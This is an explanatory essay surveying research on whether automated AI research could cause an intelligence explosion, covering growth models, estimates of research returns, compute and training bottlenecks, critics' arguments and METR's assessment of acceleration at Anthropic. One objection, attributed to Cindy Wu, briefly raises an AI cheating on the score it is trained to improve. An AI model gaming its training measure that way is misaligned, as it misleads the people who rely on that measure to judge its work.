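In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that an automated workforce could do the equivalent of 20 million working days of research every day. They divide the number of tokens (word fragments) OpenAI can generate daily, about 10 trillion, by the number AI models produced per attempt at research tasks with an eight-hour limit, about 500,000. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even two million researchers would far outnumber the thousands of people that leading companies employ.

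This assumes that an AI as good as a human expert will need no more computing power than today's models. The first such AI might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until better software reduced the computing power needed.

### A loop that fizzles and one that explodes

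Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher initially writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough improvements to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time, but the work triples, so progress slows down.

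Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. If this went on forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

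### The growth model

Economists who study innovation have a general version of this. If *A* is the level of software and *E* is the amount of research labor, then

rate of change of A = c × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

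Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *A* also doubles the research labor, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives

growth rate of A = k × A^s, where s = λ − β

and *k* is another constant. Each time software doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^s, so the next doubling takes 1/2^s times as long as the last.

Most papers report the ratio *r* = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is above 1, *s* is positive and growth accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In the toy example, *r* is about 0.6 when the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, and about 1.7 when it rises by half.

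The value of *r* determines whether growth accelerates, and *s*, which equals β × (*r* − 1), determines how sharply. The same *r* can therefore go with quick or slow acceleration, depending on β.

### Ten doublings

Ten doublings multiply the level of software by 1,024. At the recent pace of software progress, they would take about four or five years. The table shows how long all ten would take in an automated loop if the first doubling took four months. The last column shows how short the first doubling would have to be for all ten to take 30 days.

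| *s* | *r*, if β is 1 | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes four months | First doubling needed for ten in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 13 months | 9 days |
| 0 | 1 | Equally long | 40 months | 3 days |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 25 years | 10 hours |

Whether progress accelerates makes the difference between 13 months and 25 years. But acceleration alone can't produce a takeoff of weeks; the pace must already be extreme when the loop starts. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings can't fit into 30 days at any value of *s*, because the first alone takes longer than that. For ten doublings to fit into 30 days at *s* = 0.5, the first has to take about nine days, and the tenth then takes about ten hours.

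A slower start can still lead to very fast progress later. In the 13-month case, the first five doublings take a little over 11 months and the last five take two months. Someone who started measuring after the fifth doubling would report a two-month takeoff, but people inside the company would have had most of a year to notice the acceleration.

### How fast the loop would start

Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, roughly the midpoint between estimates of eight months for training language models and four months for running them. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of 4.5 months for training. A first doubling in nine days would be about 20 times as fast as the six-month estimate and 15 times as fast as the 4.5-month one.

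Full automation might speed up progress immediately, because many more researchers would be at work. Forethought suggests a rough doubling time of a month or two soon after AI takes over the research. If the first doubling took one month and *s* were 0.5, ten doublings would take a little over three months.

Taken literally, the growth model allows a much bigger initial jump. Going from several thousand researchers to several million multiplies the workforce by about 1,000. If λ were only 0.43, progress would be 20 times as fast, enough for a nine-day doubling. If λ were 1.4, a value Chan and colleagues derive from data on AI research, progress would be about 16,000 times as fast, and software would double every 12 minutes. Chan and colleagues leave this jump out of their calculation and start from today's 4.5-month doubling time.

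The model was never meant for jumps this large. In it, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. AI experiments also contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work and learn from each other's results.

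So at any moment there is a limit to how much research effort a field can usefully absorb, and raising that limit is itself a research problem. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the standard conclusion about *r* holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
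- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An *r* above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model but doesn't guarantee one.

Automated researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start a project with identical knowledge and share everything they write. This might allow a large one-time jump in speed. But identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

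Few people have studied how large the initial jump would be. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. Until someone has good measurements of this kind, a first doubling of nine days remains possible, though much shorter than Forethought's guess of a month or two.

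### Estimates of *r*

Because no company has fully automated its research, estimates of *r* come from a time when people did nearly all of it. Researchers compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If software doubled four times while total research effort doubled twice, *r* was 2.

Forethought collected central estimates for five fields from Epoch AI:

| Field | *r* |
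| --- | --- |
| Programs that solve logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little training data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (a standard way to find the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these to today's leading AI. The estimate's uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4, so a fizzle remains possible. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

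Ho and Whitfill measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If a neighboring field supplied many of the ideas and grew at a different rate, their estimate would be too high or too low.

The data also miss some kinds of progress. Many improvements come after the main training run, for example from better tools for a finished model, and Forethought thinks counting these could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities could plausibly double it again, since most of the estimates measure only how much less compute AI needs to do things it could already do. This leads Forethought to a best guess of about 1 to 4 for *r*.

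But that range comes from years when computing power was growing quickly. The transformer design, for example, improves performance a lot at large scale but relatively little at small scale. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers therefore depended on having more chips. To account for a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers its best guess to between about 0.5 and 2. When Ho and Whitfill account for computing power, their estimated returns fall by about a factor of three, to below 1.

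These adjustments are mostly judgment calls, and they are larger than the difference between the image recognition estimate and 1. The evidence makes a software intelligence explosion plausible but doesn't show that *r* would be above 1 when AI took over the research.

### How large and how quick

Even a feedback loop that dies out could first produce a lot of progress. Forethought considers a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought roughly equates this to AI's total yearly progress today, including gains from better chips and higher spending, but it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

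If *r* is 3 instead, the next four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the first ten doublings take about 80 days in total. So even with *r* near the top of Forethought's range before the allowance for fixed chips, a loop that starts with a one-month doubling takes nearly three months to improve software a thousandfold.

Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and use averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, software is improving ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. An extension of their calculation gives less than eight weeks for the next ten doublings. That could amount to a takeoff of weeks, but it would follow almost a year and a half of full automation, and *r* would have to stay high while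 software improved several hundred thousandfold.

A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas λ is at most 1 in the standard models. If *r* stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17 when λ is 1, and nearly four years when λ is 0.5.

The size of an explosion also depends on how much software can improve before it reaches physical limits. Near those limits *r* must fall below 1, and at the limits it reaches zero. Forethought sees no reason to expect the limits to be just above human level. People are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. The first AI to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be plenty of room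 to make training more efficient.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated many combinations of the initial speedup, the distance to the limits and *r*. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

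The paper's figures for the limits are especially speculative because they came from asking people how much more efficient than the brain AI could become. In a discussion of the paper, one co-author accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than in the simulation. A wider range would give very large explosions a higher probability, and small ones too if it also extended downward.

These forecasts are close to Davidson's earlier view. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, he guessed that AI would go from human level at virtually all cognitive tasks to superintelligence in less than a year. His main reason was that human-level AI would multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold, and software was already doubling about once a year.

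Forethought is also unsure whether the loop would accelerate at all. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could sustain the acceleration at about 50%, with higher odds if AI also improves chips and their production. Davidson helped write most of the sources for these estimates, including the paper by Chan and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

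Economists also use "explosive" for growth far too slow to be a takeoff of weeks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This shows that fairly little automation elsewhere could make growth explosive, but six years is long enough for governments to pass laws and for rivals to catch up.

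### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The standard model treats progress that makes an AI cheaper to run as interchangeable with progress that lets it do new things. If so, enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace a brilliant one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

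If AI becomes cheaper but no more capable, people still have to do the tasks it can't, and those tasks limit how fast research can go. With the value Tadepalli uses for how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited copies of an AI that can do half of all research tasks would increase research capacity only about sixfold. If the AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

If AI becomes more capable but needs just as much computing power to run, the number of copies a company can run limits how much research it can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of 10,000 more. Even if AI could do every task, the company would have the equivalent of at most 11,000 researchers.

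Capability and efficiency therefore each have their own *r*, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli bases his estimate for capability on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them, has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli puts the returns on capability at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and the returns on efficiency at only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

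An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. None occur in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves slowest, compared with 85% of simulations in the fifth where it improves fastest. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by about a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the result substantially.

The 49% is the chance that growth keeps accelerating. The chance of a takeoff lasting only weeks is much lower. If *r* were 1.07, β were 1 and the first doubling took four months, ten doublings would take about 32 months, compared with 40 months without acceleration. An explosion that barely meets the definition would be hard to tell from steady growth for years.

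The distinction also affects how to interpret the earlier estimates of *r*. Most of them measure how much less computing power it takes to *train* a system of a given quality, but the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on how much computing power it takes to *run* them. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar in both cases.

Capability is harder still to measure, because it has no natural scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, but their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. So whether AI progress is "accelerating" can depend on the choice of scale.

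An explosion in efficiency alone would give a company a vast number of AI researchers, each roughly as capable as its existing AI. That might be enough to put the company far ahead of its rivals, but it wouldn't have superintelligence unless those researchers also found ways to make AI more capable.

### How long each round takes

The growth model treats progress as continuous, but a real company works in rounds. In each round, it has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the length of a round the *generation time* and argues that other models have neglected it.

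In the standard model, any *s* above zero makes software infinitely good by a definite date. In the 13-month example above, this would happen less than two weeks after the tenth doubling. Hardly anyone expects that literally, and Ord shows that it can't happen even in theory if rounds have a minimum length, because only a limited number of rounds fit into any period and each can add only a limited amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, a system that improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue that pattern forever without becoming infinitely good on any date.

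A takeoff of weeks therefore requires either very short rounds or very large gains in each. If a round takes a week, only four fit into 30 days, and each has to improve software nearly sixfold for a total gain of a thousandfold. With daily rounds, each has to improve it by only about 26%.

Some rounds of improvement already take seconds, as when an AI rewrites its own instructions and tools. But instructions and tools are a small part of what makes AI good at research, and Ord expects the gains from rewriting them to run out quickly if nothing else improves. Preparing and training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips can take decades.

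Ord thinks it quite plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI took over the work, the rounds of improvement would get shorter and growth would accelerate. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher speed, then level off as software approached its limits.

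If that is right, the acceleration is temporary, and the length of a takeoff depends largely on the speed reached when acceleration stops. If each of the shortest rounds doubled the level of software, ten doublings would take 30 days with three-day rounds and nearly five months with two-week rounds. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main training run and the later stage when models learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

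## What would stretch the process from weeks to years

More research labor speeds up research only if nothing else runs short. AI companies also need chips to test ideas on, time to train each new model, and people for whatever AI still can't do. To build AI that excels at more than AI research, they may need data from the outside world. The length of a takeoff depends on how much these limits slow progress once AI does the research.

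### Chips for experiments

An automated researcher can propose many changes to a training method, but it usually has to train and compare models to learn which changes help. Suppose a company's research labor rises a hundredfold while its stock of chips stays the same. Research speeds up a great deal if careful thought can replace many experiments, which would make labor and compute *substitutes*. If every idea needs its own test, they are *complements*, and most of the new researchers spend their time waiting for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this bottleneck among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

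Economists measure how far one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. A common formula, for the case where labor and compute matter equally at the start, is

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With compute fixed, it gives these results:

| σ | Research effort when labor rises 100-fold | Limit with unlimited labor |
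| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 35 times as much | None |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 0.89 | 7 times | About 270 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

A σ below 1 always implies a limit, but the limit can be very high. At 0.89 a company could make a lot of progress before reaching it, while at 0.5 the first hundredfold increase in labor captures nearly all the possible gain. The limit also depends on compute's initial share of research effort. If that share were a fifth instead of half, the limit at 0.5 would be fivefold.

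The highest and lowest values in the table are close to two estimates from the same study, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One estimate is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The more a company responded by increasing its compute per employee, the more easily it can presumably substitute one for the other. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

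Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that a useful experiment has to be close in scale to the company's leading model, or at least to a fixed fraction of it. Leading models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, which suggests that nothing could replace them. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

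If the second estimate is right, a software intelligence explosion is very unlikely. It would happen only if improvements made further improvements so much easier that even a fixed team of humans could start one.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Their headcounts include people who don't do research, and they took many of the wages from job postings. The second estimate also depends heavily on a guess that research compute was always a third as large as training compute, which fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they changed how they calculated the price of compute.

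Both later joined a larger group of economists who reviewed the evidence and called the findings inconclusive (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The group suggests that companies could settle the matter by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

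People who doubt that compute will be a bottleneck reply that small experiments can substitute for large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and that more research could improve the predictions. If a test at a thousandth of full scale were good enough, researchers could run a thousand tests with the compute that one used before. But this would be a one-time gain, and compute would become the limit again as labor grew unless the predictions kept improving. Some methods also only show their value at large scale.

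Automated researchers also run on chips, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham et al.).

Buying more chips raises the limit only slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year. In a newer estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Even at the faster rate, supply rises only about 10% in 30 days, so a takeoff of weeks would have to rely on the chips already there. A tenfold increase takes about two years at the faster rate and two and a half at the slower one. If research could speed up only as fast as the supply of compute grew, a tenfold speedup would take equally long.

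Tadepalli's model, in which an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Accounting for a shortage of compute for experiments or training would lower that percentage.

### Training the next model

Companies currently take three months or more to train a new model, according to Chan and colleagues. A 30-day takeoff would be over before a single training run had finished. Starting a new run every week wouldn't remove the delay, because each finished model would still be based on ideas from three months earlier. With that delay, AI can build on its own improvements only about four times a year.

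A company can avoid the wait by improving the model it already has. It can train that model further on particular skills, build better tools around it, or find ways to run more copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues consider this a plausible workaround but say nobody knows how much progress it allows. For a takeoff of weeks, these improvements would have to provide nearly all the progress from a system that can automate AI research to one far beyond any human, without a new base model.

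The other way to avoid this delay is to shorten the training runs. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered an AI that makes training slightly faster for its successor, which does the same for the next, and so on. In Ord's account of their analysis, this would keep shortening the generation time, but they don't suggest it could continue forever.

A company can use more efficient training either to finish sooner or to build a better model. Suppose the current model took 90 days to train, and each generation makes training four times as efficient. If the company keeps every run at 90 days, each model gets four times the effective compute of the last, and effective compute grows 64-fold in three generations, or 270 days. If it makes each run half as long as the last, each model gets only twice the effective compute of the one before. The runs then take 45 days, 22.5 days, about 11 days and so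 on, and the same 64-fold increase takes six generations but only 89 days.

Shorter runs could cut the time spent on training from nine months to three, but not easily to weeks. In this example, all future runs together take almost exactly as long as the last run before the takeoff, so 30 days would be enough only if companies were already training their leading models in 30 days. The calculation leaves out the time needed to find each fourfold improvement.

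Shortening training runs from 90 days to one week would take a 13-fold gain in training efficiency, even if the company used none of it to build better models. That is a little under four doublings, or about 17 months at the recent pace of one every 4.5 months. A company could shorten its runs before it automated its research, and then training time would no longer rule out a takeoff of weeks. But competition discourages this, because a company that gives up capability for speed falls behind in the meantime.

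### The slowest step

The economist Charles Jones argues that automation is limited by *weak links*, the tasks that remain hard to improve after everything around them has become fast and cheap. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI's effect on innovation, traces the idea through several papers. Aghion, Jones and Jones had found earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, that AI that produces ideas could in principle cause unlimited growth, but that growth would still depend on whatever was hardest to improve.

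If a research project has ten steps that each take a day, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the project still takes one day. Research then goes ten times as fast, and improving the AI at those nine steps can't make it any faster. Automating 99% of the work raises the limit to a hundredfold speedup.

These limits are lower than Tadepalli's, which allow a 370-fold increase when AI can do 90% of research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. Without any substitution, the same formula gives only a tenfold increase. So the size of the slowdown depends on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. This is much like the σ for compute, and nobody has measured either well for AI research.

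The technology itself can also have weak links. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total computing power. If AI eliminates the computing needed for one, overall efficiency only doubles. Other improvements have low ceilings. Code that already uses a chip at half its theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever takes few resources to check, such as the speed of a finished model. Progress then slows until AI can also improve things that take many resources to check, such as the design of a new model. Someone in the middle of a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

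The usual reply is that bottlenecks are temporary. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments for and against very rapid growth, points out that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, and concludes that slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

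Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a prominent critic of claims about imminent superintelligence, doubts that the final tasks will be automated like the rest. He expects companies to give AI any work they understand well enough to specify. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster than before.

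That precedent shows that a high percentage can mislead, since writing code was only part of the job. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because AI keeps taking over more of the other parts. The delay lasts from when most of the research is automated until the rest is. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the rest.

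Weak links could even make the last part of a takeoff steeper. While people still do 1% of the work, extra AI researchers add little beyond a hundredfold speedup. If AI then learns to do the last 1%, the company can immediately use all the AI labor that had been idle.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, combined several of these brakes into one argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimated that the feedback loop between AI and AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but not a sudden jump to superintelligence.

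In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) sums up the case for a slower takeoff in four points. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each gain in ability speeds research up by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. Naam adds that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down, because each advance is harder to find than the last, so a company could automate more and more of its research without getting any faster. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, Naam (2026) also questioned how much companies would gain from running huge numbers of agents in parallel.

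Naam's essay uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own calculation puts the loop much closer to the threshold. They measure AI's ability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. In their model, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

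By that estimate, the loop needs to be about 1.7 times stronger. With the same threshold, Naam's range would mean a gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point. A difference that large shows how little anyone knows about the size of the effect. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, so 9% may well be too high. But Cunningham and colleagues also see the effect growing, and a loop that is too weak in 2026 may be strong enough once AI does most of the research. The point about acceleration now looks weaker, because METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speedup.

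Progress can still accelerate below the threshold, because companies keep adding chips and people. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated even as each unit of it became more expensive.

### Patel's replies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to criticism of an essay he published in November. He concedes that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't edit his videos. But he argues that AI can speed up AI research without being good at everything, because AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has gone from poor to superhuman in a few years. In both fields, an AI can try something, check the result and learn from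 it thousands of times.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that this skips the hard part, which is finding a score for the AI to improve that reflects what people want and that the AI can't cheat on. Patel answered that AI research already has such measures. The main one is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which the first stage of training improves directly. Others could include how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

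He also had to explain where the data would come from. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, trained models with combinations of data sets and designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. This supports the skeptics less than it first seems to, because the data had improved mostly through better ways to filter it and generate artificial examples. An automated AI researcher could do that work without being an expert in anything else.

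Patel's replies are more convincing on whether AI can learn to do AI research than on whether the results would carry over to everything else. He points out that the transformer was designed to improve translation, and that reasoning models began with high-school math and simple coding problems, yet both proved useful almost everywhere. But his own example of the video editor shows how uneven the results can be, since six years of general improvements have produced a system that outdoes mathematicians but can't yet do an ordinary creative job.

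He also expects takeoff to last longer than weeks. He expects AI research systems to fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into a single year. By the end of that year, AI would be about as generally capable as people and on course to overtake them rapidly.

### From AI research to everything else

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project distinguish two milestones that people often treat as one. A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) is so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the second follows soon after the first, automating AI research leads almost directly to superintelligence. Reed (2026) calls that a natural inference but rejects it in *Automating R&D is not sufficient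 for superintelligence*.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people disagree most about this step. Those who expect superintelligence later often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think progress will then run into limits that no AI company can remove by itself, such as a shortage of data from other fields. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't settled on a view. His main point is that evidence of faster AI research, including METR's report on Anthropic, is not evidence of how long the next step would take.

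Cunningham and colleagues include the same possibility in their model by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy but don't feed back into AI research. Algorithms could therefore keep improving at an accelerating rate while broad capabilities improved much more slowly.

The process could take years instead of weeks because of how AI learns. In math and coding, models learn from whether their own attempts succeed, and a computer can check each attempt in seconds. Chan and colleagues note that feedback in biology may be slower, noisier or more expensive. Learning from internet text or human demonstrations doesn't solve this, because the supply of text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028, and people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to a system that is already better than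 they are.

Suppose that mastering a skill takes 1,000 attempts, each of which depends on the result of the one before. The AI would need about 17 hours if each result takes a minute, but nearly three years if each takes a day. If it could instead run 100 attempts at a time, the three years would shrink to ten days. But if each result takes a month, as it might for an experiment on living things or a change in how a business operates, even running 100 at a time would take ten months.

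One way around this is to learn more from each example. People become experts on far less data than AI uses, so there must be much more efficient ways to learn, and an automated research workforce could look for them. It could also build simulations, though these teach an AI about a field only as far as someone already understands it. If such methods work well enough, SAR could lead to TED-AI in months. If they don't, the order in which AI masters fields will depend on how quickly each provides feedback.

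Slow progress in some fields wouldn't necessarily make a takeoff safe. Hacking is largely digital and gives quick feedback, so AI could become superhuman at it long before it could outdo doctors or diplomats. Chan and colleagues think superiority in only a few fields might give society more time to respond, but they also name cyberspace as a place where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

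### What each brake rules out

| Brake | Rules out weeks? | Rules out months? | Prevents any takeoff? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New models take three months to train | Yes, unless runs shrink first or existing models improve enough | No | No |
| Experiments need chips, and labor can't replace them | Yes | Yes | Only if chip supply also stops growing |
| People still have to do some essential tasks | Yes, while the tasks last | Probably, while they last | Only if AI can never do them |
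| Other fields need slow feedback from the real world | Yes, in those fields | In the slowest fields | No |

Training time is the best-established source of delay, because anyone can observe how long companies' training runs take, but it also adds the least, perhaps three to nine months. The delays that could add years all depend on things nobody has measured well, such as how far labor can replace compute or how many research tasks will be hard to automate.

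None of the four would prevent a takeoff by itself. Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself speeds up progress while the supply of chips more than doubles every year. For progress to level off well short of superintelligence, either the loop would have to stay weak and the supply of chips stop growing, or AI would have to remain permanently unable to do some essential part of the research. Growth in chips could end for lack of power or money, or because governments stopped it.

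A takeoff limited by compute would be gradual and fairly easy to follow from outside, because chip supply grows steadily. But a takeoff limited by a few tasks that still needed humans could look slow for years and then finish in months once AI learned to do them.

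## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

The best evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

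### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it used mostly to analyze data.

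METR's evaluators didn't try Anthropic's unreleased models themselves, but they saw the models' scores and learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With those dates, METR could put the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers the dates one of the most useful details in the assessment.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

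The real uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only errors in each model's score. The index also depends on assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. So the index alone can't show whether the pace has barely changed or nearly tripled.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

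METR's overall judgment also draws on the evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought the pace had about doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

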